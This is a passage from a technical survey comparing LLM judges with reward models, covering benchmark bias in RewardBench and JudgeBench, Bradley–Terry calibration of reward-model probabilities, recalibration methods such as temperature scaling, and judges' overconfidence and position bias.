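| LLMBar's adversarial pairs, built to fool LLM judges | 319 | Could hurt judges |
| PRM800K: a reference solution to a mathematics problem and a model's incorrect one | 447 | Could help reward models trained on PRM800K |
| Prior Sets: test sets from older preference datasets | about 17,000 | Could help reward models trained on the matching training sets |

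The MT-Bench pairs are the clearest case. Lambert and colleagues matched answers that GPT-4 had rated high out of ten with answers it had rated low. The easiest pairs match a 10 with a 1, and the hardest match a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. They then checked the pairs by hand and removed about 10%.

Checking the labels by hand removes wrong ones, but the test still favors GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 had given a bad answer a 9 and a good answer a 3. A person checking that pair would have rejected it, so it would never have reached the benchmark. The benchmark therefore leaves out GPT-4's worst mistakes but counts every mistake a reward model makes on the remaining pairs.

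The AlpacaEval pairs have a weaker version of the same problem. The researchers chose which models to pair by their win rates, which came from an LLM judge, and again checked each pair. Few people would dispute that GPT-4 Turbo, with a win rate of 97.7%, is a better model than Alpaca 7B, with 26.5%. Still, all 358 pairs in the Chat section were initially chosen using an LLM judge's assessments.

The LLMBar pairs, which make up 70% of the Chat Hard section, were designed to mislead judges. In many of them, the rejected response is well written but answers a slightly different instruction. The pairs misled reward models too, though their design should have put judges at a disadvantage. Starling-RM-34B picked the right response in 92% of the hardest MT-Bench pairs but in only 31% of the LLMBar pairs whose rejected response came from a closely related instruction. So the purpose of a set of pairs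 doesn't reliably predict which evaluators will do badly on it.

Training data can give reward models an advantage that prompted judges don't have in the same form. Lambert and colleagues note that UltraRM-13B and PairRM were trained on the training portions of datasets whose test portions appear in Prior Sets. Even if the two portions share no questions, a model trained this way has learned what those labelers liked. Tan and colleagues suspect a more direct overlap in mathematics. PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, is popular training data for reward models, and the best reward models reached up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs but only 64% on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is also harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the overlap helped.

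RewardBench 2 avoids some of these problems. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked that the prompts didn't overlap with 20 common benchmarks. They verified the math answers by hand and used code to check whether answers followed most of the precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

The labels in its Factuality domain, however, come from LLM judges. GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses in each set, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. This removed sets where GPT-4o was wrong and Claude was right, but if both made the same mistake, it became the label, and an evaluator that judged those responses correctly would lose a point.

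This could also help reward models that learned from the same judge. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two collections of preference data. One, the Tulu mix, consists of 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o. The other, from Skywork, combines existing preference datasets. With every starting model, the Tulu version scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on Factuality. Skywork's data was generally better for the Safety and Focus domains.

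The Tulu data may contain more examples of factual errors. But we would also expect this result if the models had learned GPT-4o's idea of accuracy and then been tested against judgments that GPT-4o helped to make. The published scores can't separate the two explanations, but labels from human fact-checkers could.

The labels in JudgeBench are based on correct answers, not on anyone's preference, though GPT-4o-mini helped filter out responses that had failed only because of their format. The possible unfairness here comes from the responses, all of which GPT-4o wrote. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so it is likely to be an unreliable judge of them as well.

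To measure this effect, the researchers built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and didn't improve on Claude's, where it scored 53.9%, probably because Claude's pairs were harder for all judges. But the ranking of the two judges reversed. A reward model built on a different language model is at less of a disadvantage on either set, so its lead over a judge may depend on which model wrote the responses.

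Researchers can reduce these effects by reporting results separately for each source, excluding labels from an evaluator under test or a closely related model, and collecting new pairs after all the evaluators have finished training. They can rarely eliminate the effects, because most language models have learned from other language models' text or preferences.

### When the comparison is worth making

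Judges and reward models can still be usefully compared. A developer who must choose one of them to pick the better of two responses needs to know how often each picks correctly, regardless of whether it writes paragraphs or returns a number. The developer can measure this by testing both on the same pairs, with the same labels and scoring rule.

Chi and colleagues came close to a direct comparison in their study of web applications. They tested judges and reward models on the same human votes, with the same kinds of material, after removing the pairs that people had called a tie. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two accuracies, so a judge got half a point if it chose a different response when the order changed. The best version of the reward model agreed with 70.8% of the votes (the paper's introduction gives 70.2%), and the best judge agreed with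 69.1%.

The remaining difference was that the reward model had trained on 20,160 earlier votes of the same kind from the same website, while the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, had no such training. The test pairs came from a later period, so the reward model hadn't seen them, and it had to evaluate newer and more advanced applications than the ones it had learned from. But it could still have learned from the earlier votes what this site's users like.

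Whether that advantage is unfair depends on the question being asked. A company that already has thousands of its own users' votes can train a reward model on them, so the advantage is real for that company and belongs in the comparison. For a developer with no such data, the result is weak evidence of how well a reward model trained on other data would do. It is also not enough to show that reward models are better than judges in general.

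The models being compared also need to be of similar age. The November 2026 paper *RightDiff* includes three prompted judges from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, but some of the generative reward models it compares them with are from 2026. If the newer reward models score higher, their lead could come from special training for the task or from two years of general progress in language models. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with current judges.

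## What does a reward model's probability mean, and is it calibrated?

When a reward model gives a response a 73% chance of winning, it predicts that people would choose that response in about 73 of 100 similar pairs. Training pushes the model towards making these predictions accurate, and they can be very accurate on pairs like those in its training data. On unfamiliar pairs, the model can give a high probability to the response people would reject.

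### Why the loss favors calibration

Suppose the training data contains many pairs of one kind, say a short, clear answer against a long, thorough one, and labelers choose the short answer 70% of the time. If the model gives the short answer probability p in all of these pairs, its average loss is:

average loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The average loss is 0.69 at p = 50%, 0.61 at 70% and 0.76 at 90%. It is lowest at exactly 70%, the rate at which labelers actually chose the short answer. Going from 70% to 90% lowers the loss a little on the pairs where the short answer won, but raises it a lot on the others. Each label records only which answer won, but training on the mix of labels moves the score gap towards 0.85, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to 70%.

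This argument holds only if the labels come from the same sort of people whose preferences the model will predict, and the new pairs resemble the training pairs.

The model also mustn't memorize its training data. Most pairs have only one label, so a model that memorizes individual pairs can keep lowering its training loss by pushing the probability of each preferred response towards 100%. Developers usually guard against this by going through the data only once, or by stopping when the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise.

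Finally, people's preferences have to fit the Bradley–Terry model. As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, the usual version assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness is in the label. The probabilities for two pairs can therefore determine the probability for a third. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both score gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and the model must give A an 88% chance of beating C. If only 73% of people actually prefer A to C, no set of scores can match all three percentages.

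Some developers deliberately train reward models toward probabilities that differ from how often labelers choose each response. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model with label smoothing, which treats every label as 90% certain. They showed that the resulting loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty that grows with the score gap. When labelers always choose A, this loss is lowest at a probability of 90%, and when they choose A 70% of the time, it is lowest at 66%. They wanted the model to do better on new kinds of data. Smoothing discourages extreme confidence, but it also trains the model to be somewhat underconfident where the labels are reliable.

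### What the scores mean

A reward model's probability depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores on each prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

*InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness data, then compared each score with the response's rank among the 100. The relationship between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* calls this miscalibration, but a model with this property could still give accurate probabilities for pairs, which is the sense of calibration discussed here.

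The free constant also causes problems for researchers who train several reward models and treat disagreement between their scores as a sign of uncertainty. If one model scores two responses 1.5 and 0.5, and another scores them 101.5 and 100.5, both give the same probability that the first response is better. But their scores for that response have a standard deviation of about 71, which wrongly suggests high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a training penalty that keeps scores centered near zero.

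Raw scores from two separately developed reward models aren't comparable either. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores that different models gave to the responses in RewardBench. Few of the distributions were bell curves, even fewer were centered on zero, and none were both. A score of 2 could be high for one model and low for another. Even if a researcher rescaled both sets of scores to the same average and spread, a gap of 1 could still mean a different probability for each model.

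The size of the gap between two responses' scores can depend on a setting that has no effect on accuracy. A model trained with DPO can also act as a reward model. Its score for a response is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write that response than the original model was, multiplied by a constant called β. Lambert and colleagues could ignore β when measuring accuracy, because it doesn't change which response scores higher. But doubling β would turn a gap of 1 into 2, which would raise the probability from 73% to 88%.

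According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers who need a reliable probability, for example to decide whether a response is safe to release, have to add a separate step that converts scores into probabilities. Comparing a single response with a reference response is one way to give it a meaningful number. Wang and colleagues have a language model write the reference, then present the two responses in both orders and average the probability that the new one is better. The result runs from 0 to 1, but it depends on how good the reference is.

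### Anthropic's preference models

The best-known early evidence of good calibration is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic paper that calls its reward models "preference models". Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two responses. In other conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

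To test calibration, the researchers held back 35% of the data. They grouped the held-out pairs by score gap and plotted how often the higher-scoring response also had the better label. A calibrated model's accuracy should follow the Bradley–Terry curve, which gives 73% at a gap of 1.

Models trained and tested only on helpfulness followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right a little more often than their scores implied. A score gap of 1 can therefore be read as a 73% win rate, or about 174 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

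The probabilities apply only to pairs where people had a fairly clear preference. The researchers left out ties and all pairs where the crowdworker had expressed the weakest available preference, so the model may be overconfident on pairs that people find almost equal.

A reward model's probabilities also reflect the preferences of the particular people who labeled its training data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs, so a model calibrated to the crowdworkers' choices could still be overconfident about the researchers' choices.

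The preference models did less well on some examples written by people. On one set of comparisons, their accuracy was 86%, but they made three very confident errors. In the worst of these, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The response labelled better says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other gives a fluent explanation with false details, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The models strongly preferred the false explanation, possibly because an Anthropic researcher wrote it and they had trained only on responses written by language models.

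### Calibration away from the training data

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how reward models judge data that differs in kind from their training data, a change called a distribution shift. They built 69 shifts and put 15 of them into a benchmark. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, a larger relative of LLaMA-13B.

In one of the 15 shifts, the better response is always the shorter one in the training data and the longer one in the test data. In another, the reward model is trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions, then tested on prompts that offer the responder a reward, such as $100, for disobeying. Others go from easy programming problems to hard ones, or from mathematics to predicting which of two online comments got more upvotes.

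Clymer and colleagues chose these 15 partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so the results show how poor calibration can become. A developer would probably see better calibration after a typical change of data.

Their metric is root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It uses the same kind of gaps as ECE, here from five bands of equal width, but combines them differently:

RMS calibration error = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + gap₃² + gap₄² + gap₅²) / 5]

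Unlike ECE, the RMS error in GENIES gives every band the same weight, however few predictions it contains, and squaring makes large gaps count for more. If one band has 90 predictions and a 5-point gap, and the only other band has 10 predictions and a 50-point gap, the ECE is 9.5 points but the RMS error is 35.5 points. A GENIES score therefore can't be compared directly with an ECE from another paper.

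Here are the average errors on the 15 shifts, along with each method's accuracy when its training data or examples came from the same source as the test data.

| Method, using LLaMA-30B | Calibration error after the shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reward model | 0.37 | 94% |
| Mass Mean Shift | 0.30 | 86% |
| Few-shot prompting | 0.51 | 61% |
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.49 | 55% |
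| Random guessing | 0.01 | 50% |

Random guessing has by far the lowest calibration error, because a guesser that reports 50% confidence is right about half the time. Its remaining error of 0.01 is probably due to chance.

The fine-tuned reward model was very accurate without a shift, but the paper's other figures imply that its average accuracy fell below 60% after one. RMS error, like ECE, doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. But a model's confidence in its own choice is never below 50%, so with accuracy that low, an RMS error of 0.37 suggests mainly overconfidence.

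The wider set of shifts suggests why this happens. A reward model trained on pattern puzzles picked the right answer to only 13% of a set of trick questions designed to elicit a particular mistake. The same base model could reach 100% when trained on such questions, so it was capable of telling the answers apart, but training on the puzzles had taught it to use a different criterion. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models often gave higher scores to text resembling what people write on the internet, whether or not it followed the instruction.

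The prompting methods compare how probable the two responses are without asking the model which is better, so the difference between 0.37 and 0.51 doesn't show that reward models outperform LLM judges. In the zero-shot method, LLaMA-30B computes the probability of each response's tokens after the prompt, and the response with the higher average log probability wins. The few-shot method does the same with five example prompts and responses placed first. A common but false statement can win because it is easy to predict. The paper's description of these methods gives no formula for turning the averages into confidence.

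GPT-4 helped filter the test data that ChatGPT had written, but wasn't tested as a judge. The study is good evidence that a reward model can lose its calibration when the data changes. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 or a newer judge would have done better on the same pairs.

### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models have often been better calibrated on general benchmarks, although studies have measured this in different ways. *RewardUQ* trained models on about 62,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and tested them on RewardBench. ECE was below 10 points with every method for the two model sizes it examined closely, 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. This result on new data is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen their training settings partly for low ECE on a validation set. The smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50%, and were slightly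 overconfident when the probability was further from 50%.

To calculate ECE, the researchers counted each pair in both orders. If every pair listed the preferred response first, "first" would be the correct answer 100% of the time in every probability band. With both orders counted, a 73% prediction for one response also appears as a 27% prediction for the other, so the researchers could check both.

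Other models are much worse calibrated before reward training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured an ECE of 26.7 points on RewardBench for Qwen-2.5-32B at that stage. One version of the paper's training method cut this to 10.6 points and another to 5.2. Accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 90.9%, so much of the improvement in ECE may have come from the model being right more often, with little change in its confidence.

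*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined this link between accuracy and calibration in reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The researchers converted each model's four scores per prompt into the probability that each response was the best. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the accuracy and calibration rankings didn't match perfectly. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small error can make an answer completely wrong.

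They also proved that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on larger sets. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order C, B, A, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a reward model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. Those equal scores also imply that each response is the favorite of 33% of people, but A and C are each the favorite of 42%, and B of only 17%.

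Process reward models estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will lead to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they too consistently overestimated this chance, especially on harder problems and when a weaker language model was writing the solution. A strong model might correctly complete a half-finished proof that a weaker one would get wrong, but a typical process reward model gives both the same chance of success.

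### Recalibration

A developer can often improve a reward model's probabilities without retraining it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every score gap by one positive number T before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model is overconfident, T should be above 1. With T = 2, a gap of 2 becomes 1 and the probability falls from 88% to 73%. (This temperature is separate from the one that controls how randomly a language model picks its words.)

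The developer chooses the temperature, T, by trying different values on labelled pairs that the model hasn't trained on and keeping the one with the lowest loss. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted one temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs, then tested the probabilities on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. Dividing by a positive number never changes which response scores higher, so accuracy stays the same.

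Platt scaling multiplies the score gap by one fitted number and adds another. *WildReward* (2026), which trained a reward model on people's everyday conversations with chatbots, fitted the scaling on half of a set of RM-Bench pairs and measured an ECE of 2.8 points on the other half. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so this is a test on familiar data. Unless the added number is zero, swapping the two responses can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%.

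Isotonic regression is a more flexible option. It can fit any curve in which a higher original score never leads to a lower probability, which helps when a model is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, but it generally needs more labelled data. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) includes it among its comparison methods for process reward models.

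None of these methods can repair a model that has learned the wrong preference. On the trick questions where the reward model was right only 13% of the time, temperature scaling could lower its confidence towards 50% but no further. A single temperature also can't fix a model that is overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about conversation, because it moves both sets of probabilities towards 50% or both away from it.

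Recalibration can also fail when the data changes. Mass Mean Shift, one of the methods in GENIES, finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates better responses from worse ones. Clymer and colleagues turned its output into probabilities with a curve fitted only to the original training data. On the new data, its calibration error was 0.30, which was lower than the fine-tuned reward model's but still large. A developer who wants reliable probabilities on a new kind of prompt needs at least some labelled pairs of that kind.

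## Does a judge's confidence match its accuracy?

A judge's raw confidence is generally higher than its accuracy, sometimes by tens of percentage points. But many judges are still right more often when they are more confident. With enough human votes, a developer can often convert a judge's confidence into a fairly accurate probability.

### Three ways to get a probability

A judge's verdict comes without a probability. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried three ways to get one.

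The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask it for a score from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. This works with any judge, but the score is only text the judge generates, and it isn't guaranteed to match how often the judge is right.

Another way to measure a judge's confidence is to repeat the question. Tian and colleagues asked each judge ten times at a temperature of 0.7, took the majority verdict, and used the share of answers that agreed with it as the confidence. If seven answers favor A and three favor B, the verdict is A with 70% confidence. This costs ten times as much as asking once. It also tends to make a judge look more confident than its token probabilities would, because a temperature below 1 raises the probability of the more likely token. At 0.7, a token with an 80% probability comes up 88% of the time.

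Repeating the same comparison is more informative when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning. The runs may disagree even if each one ends in a confident verdict.

The third way is to read the token probabilities at the point where the judge writes its verdict. The model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. If l_A and l_B are the logits of "A" and "B", then:

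P(A) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B))

confidence = the larger of P(A) and P(B)

The judge's probability of choosing A is P(A) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B)), where l_A and l_B are its logits for the tokens "A" and "B". Dividing the top and bottom by exp(l_A) gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with logits in place of reward scores. The formula ignores all other tokens. If the model gives "A" 72%, "B" 18% and everything else 10%, P(A) is 72 / (72 + 18) = 80%.

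### Why a chat model's token probabilities can mislead

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Like the reward-model loss, the loss for this task is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

Developers then train the model further to make it a helpful assistant, and this post-training often includes reinforcement learning. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it will be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them, but if it always answers A, it will be right on 70%. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%.

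OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's token probabilities for multiple-choice answers on MMLU against how often those answers were right. The probabilities matched accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards, even though post-training had made the model more factual and better behaved.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause of miscalibration by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The original version and one trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained on example conversations and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike the losses used to train the first two versions, the DPO loss isn't lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

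The damage isn't always large. On medical exam questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. All three studies used questions with known answers, so they show what post-training can do to token probabilities but don't measure a judge's calibration.

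Reasoning before the verdict can distort the probabilities further. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) had a language model compare pairs of responses and used its probabilities for "A" and "B" as training labels. When the model reasoned first, it usually stated its choice in the reasoning, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated.

The researchers dealt with this by keeping every such probability between 40% and 60%, so a 99% became 60% and a 1% became 40%. In Bradley–Terry terms, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.4. Models trained with these limits behaved better and more robustly, while models trained without them learned to give more extreme responses. The limits keep overconfident labels from having too much influence on training, but they don't make the labels calibrated. If the model's choices were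 right 90% of the time, a label of 60% would be far too low.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench but measured token probabilities for only eight. The table gives results for seven of the 14.

| Judge | Accuracy when stating its confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten repeated verdicts | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | – |
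| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-4o's error was between 39 and 47 points, depending on the method. The two best reasoning models had errors of about 12 points when they stated their confidence.

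No method was best for every judge. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than token probabilities for six of the eight models that had both measures, and a lower error than repeated verdicts for nine of the 14. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception in both comparisons. Its results also show that reasoning doesn't always push token probabilities to the extremes. In the token-probability test, its accuracy was 78.3% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.8 points, so its average confidence must have been between about 71% and 85%.

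The lowest accuracies in the table are surprising because guessing should get 50% on a two-way choice, yet Mistral Nemo got 20%. The paper doesn't explain these results, but the most likely reason is JudgeBench's scoring rule, which counts it as an error when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. A judge can therefore score far below 50%, and reversing Mistral Nemo's verdicts would not necessarily get 80%.

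If that is the reason, it also inflates the calibration errors. Suppose a judge evaluates 100 pairs in both orders and reports 70% confidence every time. It is right both times on 50 pairs, wrong both times on 10, and flips on the other 40, so it is right once on each of those. Overall, 70% of its verdicts are right, and it is perfectly calibrated. If each flipped pair counts as an error, its accuracy falls to 50% and its ECE rises from 0 to 20 points.

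The published figures limit how much this could matter. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 89%. In the most favorable case, where all of its failures were flips, about 75% of its individual verdicts were right and its confidence was still 14 points too high. So GPT-4o was overconfident by 14 to 39 points under either way of counting. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence gives a range from almost nothing to 12 points.

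JudgeBench is also especially hard for GPT-4o, which wrote the responses being judged, and the newest judges have much less room to be overconfident on it. Norman and colleagues measured Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at 96.4%, so even if it gave 100% confidence on every judgment, its ECE would be only 3.6 points.

Tian and colleagues reduced calibration error by having one model read the other judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations before making its own choice. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 11.8 to 6.4 points. A simple majority vote reached 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.8 points. The results depend heavily on which model combines the verdicts. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 49.7% and ECE rose to 44.1 points.

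### Stated and token probabilities on the same pairs

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg compared two of these methods on 490 pairs of chatbot responses. In one, the judge stated the probability that response A was better. In the other, Landesberg read the token probabilities of "A" and "B". The table shows how often A was better in each band.

| Probability band for A | Average stated probability | A was better | Average token probability | A was better |
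|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap was 12 points for stated probabilities and 27 for token probabilities. These are unweighted averages of the five gaps, not ECEs, so they can't be compared directly with Tian and colleagues' figures. Most of the token probabilities were below 20% or above 80%, where the gaps were 29 and 37 points, so their ECE was probably somewhat higher than 27.

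When the token probability for A was close to 1, A was better only 61% of the time. Landesberg suggests that a model asked for a single letter has already settled on an answer, while asking for a probability makes it assess how uncertain the choice is. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it, and DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern on JudgeBench.

Stated probabilities weren't reliable either. When the judge gave a probability of about 69% that response A was better, A was better only 46% of the time. In another test in the same paper, a judge gave a range for each of its scores. These ranges were supposed to contain the reference score 95% of the time, but only 74% of them did.

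### High confidence in two opposite verdicts

A judge that changes its verdict when the responses swap places should ideally show some uncertainty in at least one of the two orders. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that this often doesn't happen. They had four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) choose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages.

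The models reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of the pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, depending on the model and dataset. On about three quarters of these pairs, the model's confidence, measured by its token probabilities, was above 95% in both orders. Exactly one of the two opposite verdicts on each pair can be right, so these high-confidence verdicts were right 50% of the time.

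Confidence was also of little use on pairs where a model made the same choice in both orders. Its average confidence was 97–99% when the choice was right and 95–98% when it was wrong. Asking again in the other order was a much better guide to whether the model was right. Choices that stayed the same were right 85–93% of the time.

Another option is to average the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose a model gives one passage a 97% chance of being better in one order and 4% in the other. The average is 50.5%, which is a reasonable description of a pair the model can't tell apart. Much of the overconfidence in a single verdict therefore comes from position bias, and averaging can remove that part. Averaging doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong in both orders.

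### The average of the distribution

A judge's token probabilities can improve its choices even when they are poorly calibrated. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two ways of using them. One takes the most likely verdict or score, which is what the judge's text output normally gives. The other averages all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability.

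Suppose a judge scores two responses separately from 1 to 9. For the first, it gives 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to an 8. For the second, it gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie on that measure. The average scores are 7.4 and 6.6, so the first response wins if averages are used.

Averaging over a judge's possible scores, instead of taking its most likely score, led to higher accuracy in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four judges, several prompt formats, and the RewardBench and MT-Bench data. When the judges scored RewardBench responses separately without reasoning, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gain came from ties, which counted as half a point. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages earned 72% of the available points on those pairs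 instead of 50%.

If the judge has only two options and sees the pair in one order, its most likely verdict and its probabilities always favor the same response. The probabilities can help when the judge sees both orders. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short explanation and then chose A, B or a tie. Taking its most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. Averaging lets the more confident verdict decide when the two conflict, so a judge's confidence can be useful even if it doesn't match the judge's accuracy.

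Reasoning reduced this benefit. When GPT-4o compared pairs from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same narrowing. Leaving out the explanation usually improved accuracy when the judges gave scores. When they picked a winner instead, the three smaller judges did better with the explanation, and only GPT-4o on RewardBench did better without it.

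These judges, from 2023 and 2024, wrote brief explanations, so the results may not apply to models trained to reason at length. One such model, GPT-5.6, judged more accurately with reasoning in Subramanian's test.

### Fitting one number to human votes

The best calibration results come from a study that didn't take the judges' numbers at face value. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, used votes from Chatbot Arena and eight open judges, each of which evaluated about 25,000 pairs. The judge scored both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The researchers averaged the six differences, repeated the process in the other order, and averaged again to get a single score gap, s. They then converted it to a probability:

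P(A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

Temperature scaling, the method used to recalibrate reward models, chooses β (equal to 1/T, where T is the temperature) to fit the human votes as closely as possible. For Qwen3-32B, the best β was 0.50, so a 2-point score gap means a 73% chance that a human voter prefers the higher-scoring response. Fitting β reduced this judge's expected calibration error (ECE) from 14 percentage points to 3.

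Seven of the eight judges ended up with an ECE between 2.7 and 5.8 points. Qwen3.5-27B ended up at 10 points and remained overconfident at every level. Kargi and Salinas measured ECE on votes from the same collection they had used for fitting, but fitting a single number to thousands of votes leaves little room for overfitting.

This seems to contradict the errors of 39 to 47 points for GPT-4o, but both can be true, mainly because they describe confidence before and after fitting. An overconfident judge may use the wrong scale and still be more confident on the pairs it gets right. Landesberg's token probabilities illustrate this. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a probability of 98% into a score gap of 3.9. Dividing that gap by 6 and converting it back gives 66%, and the same steps turn 3% into 36%. The observed rates were 61% and 31%, so one number would remove most of the error in the two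 bands that held most of the pairs. (The 6 here is picked to fit the table, so this is an illustration and not a test. The middle bands would still be well off.)

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports a similar result for question answering. GPT-4o's raw confidence was 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions, yet after recalibration its expected calibration error was at most 4.8 points on any benchmark. Recalibration can lower the confidence of all the 100% answers together, but it can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones, because they all start with the same number.

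The studies also used different data and treated flips differently. Tian and colleagues used hard questions with correct answers and probably counted flips as errors. Kargi and Salinas used human votes, averaged the two orders, and recorded flips as ties. They measured calibration only on pairs where both the person and the judge picked a side, which excluded the flips.

These probabilities leave out ties, which people chose for about 40% of the Arena pairs. A 73% probability is therefore the chance that a person prefers A, given that the person has a preference. When Kargi and Salinas counted each human tie as half a win for both sides, the fitted β fell by almost half. A 2-point gap would then mean about 64% for Qwen3-32B.

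In Kargi and Salinas's data, score gaps helped identify which verdicts to check. Judges agreed with people 53% of the time when the gap was very small and 85% of the time when it was over 4 points, so a developer could send the close pairs to a person. A low ECE alone doesn't mean that confidence can be used this way.

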